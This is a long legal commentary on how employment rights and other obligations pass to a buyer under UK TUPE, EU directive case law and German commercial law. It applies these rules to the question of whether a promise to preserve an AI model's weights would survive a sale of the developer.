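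Mr Gallagher's right, unlike the one in *MITIE*, was not in his employment contract. He worked for Total Exploration and Production UK, and in 2018 he joined its share incentive plan by signing a separate agreement with the company and the plan's trustees. Employees could put up to 10% of their basic salary into shares each month, and the company paid for two more shares for every one they bought. His membership ended when his employment passed to Ponticelli on 1 May 2020. Ponticelli offered him a single payment of £1,855 and declined to set up a plan of its own.

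Ponticelli argued that the employee's rights did not arise "under or in connection with" his employment because he had freely chosen to enter a separate contract. It compared the plan to subsidised gym membership. The Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, rejected the argument in *Ponticelli Limited against a decision of the Employment Appeal Tribunal* (2023). It found that the plan, which was funded by deductions from his salary, was an integral part of his overall financial package. The judges thought gym membership might transfer too if it belonged to such a package. They were also concerned that, on Ponticelli's reading, an employer could defeat TUPE by putting every benefit except basic salary into separate contracts.

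Mr Gallagher was therefore entitled to join a substantially equivalent plan. *MITIE* remains good law, because Ponticelli's lawyer accepted that it was correctly decided and the Court of Session approved its approach. *Ponticelli* also remains good law, and tribunals in England normally follow the Scottish court's interpretation of legislation that applies in both countries. The Court of Appeal's later decision in *ABC v Huntercombe* is consistent with *Ponticelli*, since Mr Gallagher was a transferring employee enforcing his own right.

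It is hard to judge how far *Ponticelli* extends to unusual promises. The Court of Session rejected the idea that a right must arise from the employment contract, which helps an employee who relies on a side agreement. But the court repeatedly referred to money in its reasons, so a promise that an employee values for other reasons would be a new case.

### Claims by people who did not transfer

Unlike Mr Gallagher and the *MITIE* employees, Mr Moore had not transferred to the company he was claiming against. He resigned from Sean Pong Tyres in April 2021, and in June he brought claims for constructive dismissal and for harassment by a colleague, Mr O. In July, Mr O moved to another company, Credential, in what Sean Pong Tyres said was a TUPE transfer. On the first day of the hearing, according to Trowers & Hamlins, Sean Pong Tyres asked for permission to argue that its liability to Mr Moore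 had moved to Credential along with Mr O.

In *Sean Pong Tyres Limited v Barry Moore (debarred)* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) rejected the company's argument that liability for a harassment claim passes to the buyer when the alleged harasser transfers. Thompsons' *Transfer of rights* explains that the EAT required a direct connection between the liability and the contract of an employee who transfers. Mr Moore's contract had ended before the transfer, so the liability to him did not pass to the buyer. The company's reading would have left him suing a business he had never worked for, and would have let a seller escape a harassment claim by transferring the harasser.

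ABC, the claimant in *ABC v Huntercombe*, was a patient and had never worked for any of the parties. She spent four months in 2018 and 2019 at a private psychiatric hospital in Maidenhead run by Huntercombe, where she alleges that staff abused her and restrained her more than 200 times. In about March 2021, Huntercombe transferred the hospital to Active Young People Limited (AYPL). Huntercombe later went into liquidation. Its insurance doesn't cover the first £250,000 of each claim, which would probably be most or all of ABC's damages, so she also sued AYPL.

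Her claim relied on vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. Lewis Silkin's *TUPE takeaways* (2025) gives the standard example of a courier company whose driver causes an accident while making deliveries. ABC argued that such liability plainly arises "in connection with" an employment contract, because it would not exist without the employment. Everyone agreed that the doctors' contracts had passed to AYPL. An earlier county court decision, *Doane v Wimbledon FC*, also supported her claim.

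On 8 September 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled against her. Lord Justice Coulson, who gave the main judgment, accepted that the words were potentially very wide. But both sides agreed that some connections must be too remote, and he used the Directive's purpose to decide which. That purpose is to safeguard rights that employees can enforce, and the two doctors had no right to have their employer held liable to a patient.

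The structure of TUPE supported the same conclusion. A seller must warn the buyer about claims by employees, but not about claims by patients or customers. On ABC's reading, AYPL could have inherited more than 50 claims, perhaps worth millions of pounds, without any right to know they existed. Lord Justice Coulson thought no policy could justify this.

The Court of Appeal's reasoning is less convincing on one point. ABC's lawyers argued that doctors are safer in practice if their employer is also liable, because a patient will usually claim against the employer. The court answered that the employee gains nothing, because the employer can recover the damages from the careless employee under *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957). But employers and their insurers seldom use *Lister*, which the court acknowledged is controversial. The decision does not depend on this point, since even a practical advantage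 would not be a right the doctors could enforce.

*ABC v Huntercombe* is now the leading UK authority on third-party claims, and *Doane* can no longer be relied on. According to Devereux Chambers' *Peter Edwards and John Platts-Mills in seminal TUPE appeal* (2026), ABC's claim is one of 52 that the High Court is due to manage together at a hearing in December 2026. *Sean Pong* still stands, and its result is consistent with *ABC*. Neither case protects a buyer from claims by the employees it takes on. If one of them was injured by the seller's negligence, or by a colleague acting in the course of work, the liability passes to the buyer with the injured employee's contract.

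Suppose an AI developer had promised a customer or a foundation that it would preserve a model's weights, and had given one engineer the job of looking after them. The engineer's contract would pass to the buyer, but the promise probably would not, for the same reason that ABC's claim did not. This would be so even though the engineer's whole job was to keep that promise.

### Pay rises agreed after the sale

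An employment contract may promise whatever terms a negotiating body agrees "from time to time". Lawyers call such a clause dynamic because its content changes with each new agreement. If it binds the buyer in full, a body the buyer has never dealt with can keep setting the buyer's wage bill for years.

Mr Alemo-Herron worked in leisure services for Lewisham council in London. His contract tied his pay to agreements made by a national council of local authority employers and unions. Lewisham contracted out the service in 2002, and in May 2004 the contractor sold the business to Parkwood Leisure, a private company. The national council agreed pay rises the following month. Parkwood refused to pay them. It could not have taken part in the negotiations, because only public employers were represented.

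In *Alemo-Herron v Parkwood Leisure* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the UK could not make such a clause enforceable against a buyer that cannot take part in the bargaining. It read the Directive together with the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court reasoned that a company taking over a public service may need to make large adjustments, and must be able to assert its interests in the negotiations that set its employees' pay. Article 8 of the Directive lets countries treat employees more favourably than the Directive requires, but in the Court's view it did not let them take away the core of the buyer's freedom to conduct a business.

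The UK responded in 2014 by adding regulation 4A to TUPE. Under it, a buyer is not bound by a provision of a collective agreement if the parties agreed it after the transfer and the buyer had no part in the bargaining. The pay scale in force on the day of the transfer continues to apply but is in effect frozen.

*Asklepios Kliniken* (2017) had a different outcome from *Alemo-Herron*. Mr Felja, a gardener, and Ms Graf, a care assistant, worked for a hospital near Frankfurt that had once belonged to a local authority. Their contracts with a private employer tied their terms to public-sector collective agreements, including later amendments. In 2008 their part of the business passed to Asklepios, which relied on *Alemo-Herron* to argue that later agreements could not bind it.

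The Court of Justice held that a dynamic clause can remain dynamic after it passes to the buyer, as long as national law lets the buyer adjust the terms, both by agreement with the employees and unilaterally. The earlier employer had freely accepted the clause, and the Directive aims to carry contracts over as they stand. Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided that German law allows both kinds of adjustment. An employer can negotiate a change or, under strict conditions, give notice of dismissal combined with an offer of new terms.

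*Alemo-Herron* and *Asklepios* both remain good law in the EU, and *Asklepios* limits how far a buyer can rely on *Alemo-Herron*. Buyers rarely find it easy to change terms unilaterally under German law, because labour courts seldom accept a pay cut without a serious financial reason. Even so, the Court held that a buyer inherits the promise only if the buyer has the power to change it later. In the UK, regulation 4A settles the question.

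### A strong rule for a limited group

These rules override the sale contract, but they protect only employees assigned to the business, who can hold the buyer to promises it never saw and did not factor into the price. Customers, patients and former employees who left before the transfer have no such protection. The Court of Appeal thought that a third party would need clear words in the legislation to claim against a buyer that was not involved in the events, because the ordinary rule is so firmly against such claims.

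The protection also weakens with time. The buyer can immediately use any power that the seller had under the contract, such as a right to revise the bonus scheme annually. It can also agree new terms with the staff if the main reason is economic, technical or organisational and entails changes in the workforce. After a year, it can renegotiate terms that came from a collective agreement, provided that the employee's contract is no less favourable overall. Once the transfer is no longer the reason for a change, the buyer can seek that change as any other employer could. *Daddy's Dance Hall* confirmed that a transfer does not prevent the buyer from making changes that the seller could have made.

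This is a sensible compromise for wages, since employees need time to adjust or find other work, and a buyer could not run a business if its employment terms were permanently fixed. It would work less well for a promise to keep something for decades.

### What one employee could claim

Suppose a London AI developer sells its business on 1 October. One of its researchers, Ms Rao, earns £78,000 a year, which is £6,500 a month, or £300 a day based on 260 working days. The seller has not paid her September salary, and she has six days of holiday left. Her contract promises a bonus of 10% of salary if the business meets its sales target for the calendar year, which it does. She puts £100 a month into a share plan like Mr Gallagher's, and the employer adds £200 in matching shares. A customer is suing the seller for £50,000 over a careless mistake she made in June.

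| Item | Amount | Who is liable after the sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September salary | £6,500 | Buyer |
| Six days' holiday | £1,800 | Buyer, as paid leave |
| Annual bonus | £7,800 | Buyer |
| Matching shares | £200 a month | Buyer, through an equivalent plan |
| Customer's claim | £50,000 | Seller |

The buyer owes the whole bonus, although Ms Rao did nine months of the work for the seller. A careful buyer would ask the seller to bear nine twelfths of it, or £5,850, through a lower price or an indemnity. Adding the salary and holiday gives £14,150 that she had earned before the sale. If all forty of the developer's employees were in the same position, the total would be £566,000, which helps explain why buyers want employee information before they agree a price.

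The share plan is harder to honour, because the buyer cannot issue the seller's shares and, if it is a private company, may not want to issue its own. Under *MITIE* it must offer something substantially equivalent, perhaps a cash plan that tracks the value of its business. A single payment of £1,855, the amount Ponticelli offered, would cover only a little over nine months of matching shares. Mr Gallagher's case suggests that Ms Rao could insist on a continuing plan instead.

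If Ms Rao objected to the transfer, her employment would end and the buyer would inherit none of these obligations. The seller would owe her the September salary and £1,800 for the holiday, and her contract would determine whether she received any of the bonus. If the German rules applied and she transferred, the seller would remain liable alongside the buyer for the September salary and £5,850 of the bonus, but she would have to claim the rest from the buyer.

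### The UK's 2026 review

The UK government has promised to strengthen TUPE. On 8 April 2026 the Department for Business and Trade opened a call for evidence, *Make Work Pay* (2026), on how common TUPE transfers are and how well the present process works. The department also asked for ideas for protecting staff better and making it easier for businesses to expand, sell or merge. Those aims will sometimes conflict, since strengthening staff rights usually raises the buyer's costs.

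Employment lawyers saw an opportunity to deal with old problems in the TUPE regime. PLC Magazine's *TUPE call for evidence heralds possible reform* (2026) says the regime has barely changed since 2006. Pension specialists asked for a narrower reform. In Professional Pensions' *SPP calls for targeted TUPE pension reforms*, their trade body said that employers should be able to move transferred staff into equivalent or better pension arrangements more simply and cheaply.

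The call closed on 1 July 2026 and does not appear to have led to any decision by early December. The government has said it will consult again before changing the law, according to Osborne Clarke's *Business transfers and outsourcing*, so new TUPE rules are unlikely soon.

A different reform will probably affect buyers first. Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, dismissing employees in order to rehire or replace them on worse core terms will be automatically unfair. In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published its decisions on which terms to include, in another paper titled *Make Work Pay*. The rules will cover moves between day and night work, or between weekdays and weekends, but not most expenses and benefits in kind. The department aims to bring them into force in March 2027 and is consulting on a revised code of practice until 17 December 2026.

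Littler's *UK Government Launches Call for Evidence on TUPE* warned that these rules could complicate TUPE's existing limits on changing terms. The rules would probably end a practice that buyers have used long after a transfer. At present, a buyer that wants to cut inherited pay two years after a sale can argue that the transfer is no longer the reason for the cut, then dismiss and rehire the staff who refuse it. From March 2027, winning that argument would no longer be enough to make the dismissals lawful.

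## Could a promise to an AI model, or to staff about one, pass with the workforce?

Under the Acquired Rights Directive and TUPE, only people pass to a buyer as employees. A promise made to an AI model therefore does not pass under these rules, even if the model does more of the developer's work than its staff do. A promise made to staff about the model has a better chance of reaching the buyer, because it is owed to people the rules already protect.

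### Who counts as an employee?

Article 2(1)(d) of the Directive defines an employee as anyone whom a member state's employment law protects as an employee. This follows *Danmols Inventar* (1985), in which the Court of Justice held that the original directive extended each country's existing protection to business transfers and did not set a common European level of protection.

The Directive does not expressly require employees to be human. The seller and the buyer must each be a "natural or legal person", but an employee need only be a "person". This wording does not bring models within the Directive at present, because a model is neither a natural nor a legal person.

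TUPE is stricter. Regulation 2(1) defines an employee as an "individual" who works for another person under a contract of service (the ordinary employment contract), an apprenticeship "or otherwise", but excludes anyone who provides services under a contract for services, such as an independent contractor. In British statutes, "individual" normally means a human being, while "person" normally includes companies too.

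### The couriers' case

The words "or otherwise" have caused a dispute about who TUPE protects. UK law recognises a class of people, usually called workers, who neither have ordinary employment contracts nor run their own businesses. They are entitled to holiday pay and the minimum wage but cannot claim unfair dismissal. They made up about 2.6% of the working population in 2019, according to research cited in the UK government's *Consultation on clarifications to the Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations* (2024).

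Three cycle couriers tested the definition in *Dewhurst & Ors v Revisecatch Limited (t/a Ecourier) & Anor* (Employment Tribunal, 2019). They had worked for CitySprint until it lost a healthcare company's delivery contract to Ecourier, which then engaged them. They claimed holiday pay and compensation for a failure to inform and consult them about the transfer. Ecourier argued that they had contracts for services and so fell outside TUPE.

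The judge held that TUPE covers workers. The Equality Act calls people in this class employees, while other statutes call them workers, so on Ecourier's reading a courier's discrimination claim could pass to the new company while her holiday pay claim did not. The judge thought this absurd and concluded that the exclusion covers only people who are genuinely in business on their own account.

Leckey (2020) called this a surprise decision that could have wide-ranging effects. The ruling does not bind other tribunals, and CMS considers the position uncertain until an appeal court rules. In 2024 the previous government proposed excluding workers from TUPE. PLC Magazine reports that the present government has not taken the proposal forward, and notes that it is hard to consult workers who may work only occasionally. In a July 2026 response to the Department for Business and Trade, Thompsons asked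 for the opposite amendment, which would write the ruling in the couriers' favour into the regulations.

Neither outcome would help a model. A worker must be an "individual" who undertakes to "perform personally" some work for another party to a contract. A model is not an individual, and it cannot be a party to a contract. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) makes the second point about a platform where AI agents post tasks for people. When someone accepts a task, the contract has to be with the agent's developer, the account's owner or the platform.

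The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is consulting until 8 January 2027 on placing less emphasis on the requirement of personal work when deciding who is a worker. That could help couriers whose contracts let them send a substitute, but an AI model would still have to be an individual with a contract to qualify.

A more inventive argument would rely on *Albron Catering* (2010), in which the Court of Justice held that staff can have an employment relationship with the company they work for even if their contracts are with another company in the same group. So the lack of a contract with the seller does not always defeat a claim. But the staff in *Albron* were people with ordinary employment contracts, and the Court only had to decide which company counted as the seller.

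### What would a legislature have to change?

Making AI models legal persons would not be enough to bring them under TUPE, since companies are legal persons and nobody employs them. The UK Parliament would also have to replace the word "individual" in TUPE, and either let models make contracts or treat their work for a developer as employment. In the EU, a member state might be able to act alone, because the Directive leaves the definition of an employee to national law.

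The new protection could be very limited. In *Correia Moreira* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the Directive does not require an employee's protection to have any particular content or quality. A statute that gave models only the right to have their weights kept might therefore be enough, provided it was employment law.

That condition could exclude some protections. In *Viggósdóttir v Íslandspóstur* (2002), a post office manager in Iceland wanted to keep her protection against dismissal when the state turned her employer into a company. The EFTA Court, which interprets the Directive for Iceland, held that the Directive applied if her protection came mainly from general employment law, but not if it came mainly from public law on civil servants. A separate statute on the welfare of AI systems might similarly fall outside the Directive.

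The legislature would also have to decide what counts as one model, because a sale of weights can leave identical copies with both companies, whereas an employee who transfers leaves the seller. Someone would need the power to bring claims for a model, since it cannot bring them itself.

### How much is a model like a workforce?

Thompsons says TUPE is meant to protect people whose employer changes through circumstances beyond their control, and who have much less bargaining power than the companies involved. Both points apply more strongly to a model, which cannot resign or refuse to transfer. Some businesses already treat software as staff in a looser sense, putting "digital employees" on the organisation chart beside people and regarding them as a parallel workforce rather than a tool, according to Linklaters' *The rise of the digital employee*.

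Fairness provides a better argument. Suppose a model helped with safety research after the developer promised to keep its weights. A buyer who acquires the research benefits from that bargain, so letting the buyer ignore the promise seems wrong. Similar reasoning underlies the TUPE rule that a buyer must pay the whole of an annual bonus that an employee earned partly under the seller.

The Directive preserves rights that employees already have, but a model has no contract to preserve. It belongs to the developer, and either passes to the buyer as property or stays with the developer.

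The comparison is also weakest for retired models, which most need protection. A buyer will look after a model that earns money, whatever the law requires, but retired models do no work and have no place in the business being sold. They are more like former employees, whose claims generally stay with the seller.

Lawyers who write about TUPE and AI usually worry about the people AI replaces. Shoosmiths' *Unintended consequences of artificial intelligence in employment* (2025) warns that using AI in place of staff could make it unclear whether a service remains "fundamentally the same" after a new provider takes it over. Ashurst discusses how far a new employer can use AI to change or replace the jobs of transferred staff. Extending TUPE's protection of employees to the software that replaces them would be an odd way to address either problem.

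These objections should stop a court from extending the present rules to cover models. They matter less to a legislature, which can create new rights. But a legislature that wanted to protect retired models could do so without treating them as employees, by requiring anyone who buys the weights to honour the seller's published commitments about those models.

### Putting the promise in staff contracts

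A developer could instead promise its employees that it will keep a model's weights. No court seems to have considered such a promise, and the commentary on TUPE does not seem to discuss it. The analysis below is therefore inferred from cases about other subjects, mostly under English law.

The promise must first be a term of the contract. Many employers put their policies in a staff handbook labelled non-contractual, and they can usually change those policies without the employees' consent. The label is not always decisive. In *Keeley v Fosroc* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a handbook section on enhanced redundancy pay was contractual because it was part of the employees' pay package and used the language of entitlement. "The company values its older models and aims to preserve them" would probably not be contractual. "The company will not delete the last copy of any model it has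 released" would have a better chance, but it would be much safer in the signed contract.

A buyer that drops a non-contractual policy might damage its relationship with the staff so badly that they could resign and claim constructive dismissal. A successful claim would get them compensation but would not preserve the model's weights. A pledge on a developer's website would give employees an even weaker claim, since they would first have to show that the developer had made the pledge to them.

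Suppose a London developer puts the sentence about the last copy into the contracts of all forty employees, then sells its business in a TUPE transfer. The duty would probably pass to the buyer, because it arises under the employment contract, which transfers with its terms intact. The employees would not need to rely on *Ponticelli*, which concerned a right in a separate agreement. Unlike the patient in *ABC v Huntercombe*, they would be enforcing their own contracts.

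The buyer could object that the clause has nothing to do with employment, and that a seller should not be able to bind buyers to any promise it likes by putting it in staff contracts. This objection has some force, because the Directive exists to protect people as employees. A court would more readily accept the clause in the contract of an engineer who maintains the archive, or of a researcher who refused to join without it.

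Timing would matter too. In *Ferguson v Astrea Asset Management* (2020), directors gave themselves guaranteed bonuses and generous termination payments shortly before a transfer. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the changes were void because the transfer was the reason for them, even though they benefited the employees. A developer that added a preservation clause while negotiating a sale would face the same objection.

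After the transfer, "the company" in the clause means the buyer. Read literally, the clause would require the buyer to preserve every model it had ever released, including those it built itself. A court would probably avoid that result. In *Morris Angel v Hollande* (1993), a manager had agreed not to deal with his employer's customers after he left. After the business was transferred, the Court of Appeal applied the restriction to that business's customers and not to the buyer's other customers. The preservation clause would similarly cover only the seller's models.

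If the retired weights stay with the seller, the buyer would owe the transferred employees a promise about files it does not have. TUPE releases the seller from that promise, so the seller could delete the files without breaking any promise to those employees, though it would still be bound to any employee who stayed behind with the same clause. *MITIE* would let a court substitute something equivalent for a benefit the buyer cannot provide, but it is hard to think of an equivalent to keeping a particular model.

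### Who could enforce it, and how?

Each transferred employee could sue on the clause in her own contract, but neither the model nor its users could. The employee would have difficulty proving a loss. Contract damages normally put the claimant in the financial position she would have been in if the other side had kept its promise, and an engineer loses no money when her employer deletes a model. English courts sometimes compensate for disappointment when an important purpose of the contract was to give the claimant peace of mind, as the House of Lords did for a house buyer in *Farley v Skinner* (2001). They would be reluctant to extend this to an employment contract.

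A court order would be more useful than damages, and the lack of financial loss could help her get one. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), a coal merchant transferred his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow £5 a week after his death. The nephew paid once and stopped. The widow sued on behalf of her husband's estate, which had lost almost nothing. The House of Lords ordered the nephew to pay her as he had promised, because nominal damages would have been inadequate.

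Courts usually avoid forcing an employer and an employee to work together, but an order not to delete a file would not do that. Courts also enforce a clear promise not to do something more readily than one that would need continual supervision. An employee would therefore have a reasonable chance of stopping a deletion, but much less chance of forcing the buyer to keep a model running for users.

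Employment tribunals cannot grant this kind of injunction, so she would have to go to the ordinary courts before the buyer deleted the last copy. She might not learn of the plan in time. A better clause would require several months' notice to all staff before any deletion.

The contract could also fix a sum for breach, so that employees would not have to prove a loss. If it promised £10,000 to each of 40 employees, a buyer that deleted the weights the day after the sale would owe £400,000. But English courts refuse to enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in performance, and the buyer would argue that an engineer has no such interest in whether an old model is preserved.

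### How the promise would fade

For a while, TUPE would keep the clause in force even if the employees agreed to drop it. A buyer often wants to move new staff onto its standard contracts, which would not contain the clause. In *Martin v South Bank University* (2003), the Court of Justice treated that kind of harmonisation as a change made because of the transfer, so the employees' agreement to it would be invalid.

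The buyer could later offer employees a pay rise in return for dropping the clause, as part of an unrelated review of contracts. Most would probably accept, since the clause has no financial value to them. The buyer might not need to ask if the contract gives the employer a power to change its terms, because TUPE lets the employer use that power. Thompsons complains that law firms are advising employers to write wider powers of this kind before the new limits on dismissal and rehiring take effect. A preservation clause would need wording that exempts it from any such power.

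Dismissing staff to remove the clause would be riskier. In *Tesco v USDAW* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped Tesco from dismissing warehouse staff to remove a pay supplement it had promised would be permanent. A promise to keep a model's weights indefinitely could be protected similarly, although Tesco's promise concerned pay that staff had accepted in return for relocating.

Ordinary staff turnover would eventually end the promise, because the buyer would have no reason to put the clause in new employees' contracts. If 15% of the remaining original employees left each year, about eight of the forty would still be there after ten years and one or two after twenty. The cost of deletion would fall from £400,000 to about £80,000 after ten years, and a buyer could settle with eight people fairly cheaply.

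The clause could state that the duty continues after an employee leaves, which would let former staff enforce it against the company they left. But if that company later sold the business, its duty to them would not pass to the second buyer, because the Directive covers only employment relationships existing on the date of the transfer.

### Would a collective agreement work better?

A promise made to a trade union would be more durable than one made to an employee, because employees resign and retire. In the UK, however, the union could enforce a collective agreement only if it was in writing and stated that the parties intended it to be legally binding. The agreement would then bind the buyer, but only as it applied to the transferred employees. It is unclear what would remain of the promise once those employees had all left.

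Without such a statement, employees would have to show that the promise had become part of their individual contracts. In *Kaur v MG Rover* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a commitment in a collective agreement to no compulsory redundancies was not suitable to become a term of each employee's contract, although it directly concerned their jobs. A promise about model weights would be harder to fit into an individual contract.

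Similarly, under German law, only terms that regulate employment, such as pay and hours, pass into employees' contracts on a transfer. Promises that an employer makes only to the union do not pass this way, and a promise to preserve weights would probably be one of these. Even if a court treated it as an employment term, the buyer would have to observe it only for the limited period that the Directive sets for collective terms, which a member state can cut to one year.

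## When does keeping the seller's name make a buyer liable in Germany?

Under section 25 of the German Commercial Code (HGB), anyone who takes over a business and keeps trading under its old name becomes liable for the debts the previous owner incurred in running it. The rule applies to asset sales, regardless of who works for the business, and helps customers, suppliers and other outsiders, who can claim nothing from the buyer under the employment rules.

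A buyer can avoid the liability with one entry in a public register, so section 25 mostly affects buyers who did not take good advice. The liability can cover more than money. German courts have held buyers to a seller's promise not to do something, which is the closest existing parallel to a promise not to delete a model's weights.

### Taking over a merchant's business

Suppose Lindner KI GmbH, a private limited company in Munich, develops a language model called Amsel. In a contract with a foundation, it promises never to delete the weights of Amsel's first version. Weber GmbH then buys Lindner's business. Under section 25, Weber becomes liable for Lindner's debts if it acquires a commercial business other than by inheritance and continues it under the previous business name.

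A business is commercial only if the seller was a merchant. In *Keine Eintragungsfähigkeit eines firmenrechtlichen Haftungsausschlusses bei Partnerschaftsgesellschaften* (2024), the Munich Higher Regional Court (OLG München) heard a case about professionals who had left one partnership and set up another with the same address and telephone number. They wanted the register to record that the new firm was not liable for the old one's debts. The court refused because a professional partnership does not carry on a trade, so section 25 did not apply. It acknowledged that some commentators want the rule to cover other businesses too, but left that change to the legislature.

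A GmbH is always a merchant because of its legal form, so Lindner would probably meet this condition even if it had never released a product. A university laboratory or a charitable association usually would not meet it.

The acquisition happens when the business's assets pass to the buyer, which may be weeks after the parties sign the contract. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), looks only at whether the buyer is in fact carrying on the business, and does not require a valid contract between seller and buyer. According to *Fortgeschrittenenklausur zum Handels- und Gesellschaftsrecht* (Reiner and Hermann, 2026), some commentators instead think the buyer must have acquired the business through a legal transaction.

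The buyer must also continue the essential core of the business, which courts judge from the viewpoint of the people who deal with it. Beurskens's *Der Unternehmensübergang („M & A“)* lists typical signs, such as the same premises, address, staff, logo and bank account. Weber would clearly be continuing the business if it went on serving Lindner's customers with Lindner's engineers, but it would not be if it bought only the weights.

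Section 25 applies to businesses with their seat in Germany, whatever law governs the creditor's contract, as Wolters Kluwer's *Business Continuation and Arbitration Agreements under German Law* explains. It would therefore not cover a sale of Anthropic's American business. If a German subsidiary sold its own business, the rule could apply, but only to debts the subsidiary itself owed.

### How much of the name must survive?

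Two German flooring companies with similar names traded side by side for about a year and a half. Industrieböden Salur GmbH (roughly, Salur Industrial Floors) had existed for years when Fußbodenbau Salur GmbH (Salur Flooring) was formed in August 2003. The newer company had the same address, telephone number and managing director as the older one, some of the same staff, and very similar letterhead. It also advertised its long experience and cited projects that the older company had completed. When the older company stopped trading, a supplier sued the newer one for goods it had delivered to the older one in 2003 and 2004.

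The BGH held the newer company liable on 24 September 2008 (VIII ZR 192/06). Gsell (2008), in *Haftung des Erwerbers bei sukzessiver Unternehmensübernahme und Firmenfortführung*, explains that a takeover can be gradual. The two companies' period of overlap did not matter because they had presented themselves to the market as one business, not as competitors.

The names were similar enough because the newer company had kept the defining part of the old one. Both combined "Salur" with a word for making floors. The BGH's general test, reproduced in Hubert Schmidt's *Rechtsprechungsübersicht zu Teil 1.3* (2013), is whether people who deal with the business still identify the new name with the old one.

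Small changes to the name rarely free the buyer from liability. The BGH found that "Aluminolwerk Schulze & Co." continued the name "Aluminolwerk Karl Schulze", because the surname was a defining element and the buyer had only dropped the first name. Under section 25, a buyer is liable even if it adds words such as "successor to". It is also liable even if it uses the old name without the seller's permission.

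But replacing a first name can be enough to avoid liability. On 18 September 2017 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided a case in which the name had changed from "Ralf B." to "Annika B." when the business was sold. According to Wolf, in *Company buyer liability in the event of continuation of the enterprise*, the court treated the first name and surname as equally characteristic, and held that the new name pointed to a completely different business. The lower court had decided the other way. The distinction is fine but makes some sense, because "Schulze" could still refer to Karl Schulze, while "Annika B." could not refer to Ralf.

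### Would keeping a model's name be enough?

A buyer of an AI developer may care more about the model's name than the company's. Weber might keep selling the model as Amsel but do business as Weber GmbH. Section 25 would then probably not apply, because it concerns the business name, or *Firma*. In everyday German, *Firma* can mean any company, but in law it means only the name a business uses in the commercial register and in its dealings, according to IHK Frankfurt am Main's *Entry in the commercial register*.

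The owner of a trade mark can sell it on its own, but section 23 HGB prohibits selling a business name without the business that uses it (Lexmea, *§ 23 HGB*). *Schutzentstehung und Schutzumfang im handelsrechtlichen Firmenrecht und im markenrechtlichen Unternehmenskennzeichenrecht* (Stüting, 2019) describes business-name law and the trade mark law on company identifiers as parallel systems that are in principle independent.

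The answer changes if the developer and its model share a name, as at Mistral and DeepSeek. If Lindner had been named Amsel KI GmbH and the buyer had traded as Amsel Software GmbH, the buyer would have kept the defining part of the business name, and the case would look much like *Salur*.

The foundation could also make the weaker argument that the public knows Lindner only as "Amsel" and that courts judge continuity from the public's viewpoint. The BGH uses that viewpoint to decide whether a buyer has continued the old business name, but the foundation would be using it to replace the business name with another name. The argument would be stronger if Lindner had traded as "Amsel", for example on its invoices and contracts, because the BGH looks at the name the seller actually used.

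Beurskens gives his students a news story that shows how easily the two can separate. BUG Computer Components AG ran two online shops, Norsk-IT and e-bug, until it became insolvent. In 2009 a company called Computer Components GmbH reopened both shops, using their web addresses under licence. Customers would have seen the same two shops, but the only words the company names shared were "Computer Components", which mainly describe the trade. (Section 25 does not apply to purchases from an insolvency administrator, so the buyer may have been safe anyway.)

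### Two debtors instead of one

Reiner and Hermann illustrate the effect of section 25 with an examination problem. W, a car dealer, agrees on 10 February 2025 to sell his business to a partnership called ABC. Ten days later, his employee buys a Porsche on his behalf for €105,000. ABC takes over the business on 1 March and trades as "ABC-OHG, Nachfolge W e.K." ("successor to W"). Nobody pays for the Porsche, and W cannot be found. The Porsche's seller can claim the full price from ABC, even though ABC's contract with W said ABC would not be liable for W's old debts.

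W still owes the money. On the prevailing view, section 25 adds the buyer as a second debtor, and the creditor can claim from either. This is better for the creditor than the UK's employment rules, under which the buyer normally replaces the seller. The buyer is also liable without limit and must pay out of all its property, even if it paid a fair price for the business and even if the business is worth less than its debts.

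The debt must come from the operation of the business, and the legal basis for the creditor's claim must have existed when the business changed hands. If Lindner signed its contract with the foundation before the sale, the promise would meet the second condition. The first is easy to meet when the seller is a company, because a company has no private debts. The rule also covers debts the buyer did not know about.

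Section 26 HGB then limits the seller's liability to debts that fall due within five years after the new owner appears in the commercial register. The creditor must also take formal steps, such as suing, within that period. If the register recorded Weber as the owner on 1 March 2027, Lindner would be free of most remaining claims after 1 March 2032, and creditors could pursue only Weber for them.

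The seller's five years of liability are long enough for a creditor to collect an unpaid invoice. But a promise to preserve weights for decades would outlast that liability, and its value would then depend entirely on the buyer.

### How a buyer avoids the liability

The seller and the buyer can agree under section 25(2) that the buyer will not be liable for the old debts. The agreement affects creditors only if the commercial register records and publishes it, or if the seller or buyer tells the creditor about it. A private clause like ABC's does not affect creditors, although it usually entitles the buyer to recover from the seller what it pays them.

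The parties must exclude liability promptly. Courts accept a notice that follows the takeover without delay, but not one that the buyer gives only after a creditor sues. A newspaper advertisement cannot replace the register entry.

In *Salur*, the BGH addressed the concern that, in fairness, a man called Salur should be able to use his own name in the flooring trade. It pointed out that he could do so without liability by registering an exclusion.

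Weber's lawyers would almost certainly use section 25(2), since lawyers who handle business sales know about it. The exclusion would cover all of Lindner's debts, including the promise to the foundation. Weber could then acquire the weights, keep Lindner's name and delete the first version of Amsel, leaving the foundation with a claim against Lindner. The parties could instead exclude every debt except that promise, but Weber would have to agree.

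If the buyer drops the old name, section 25(3) makes it liable for the seller's debts only for a special reason. The main example is a buyer that announces, in a way customary in business, that it is taking over those debts. The buyer can also agree with an individual creditor to take over or join in a debt, as IHK Arnsberg's *Haftung bei Firmenfortführung* notes.

This could matter for AI developers because a buyer may want to reassure the public. Suppose Weber renamed the business but announced on its website that it would honour all of Lindner's existing obligations, including those about its models. The foundation could argue that the announcement made Weber liable for the promise. A vaguer statement that Weber "shares Lindner's values" would not be enough. Neither statement would create a duty that Lindner never had, because section 25(3) concerns the seller's existing debts.

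### Why should a name carry debts?

German lawyers have never agreed on why section 25 exists. The disagreement matters here because some theories fit unpaid invoices much better than other kinds of promises.

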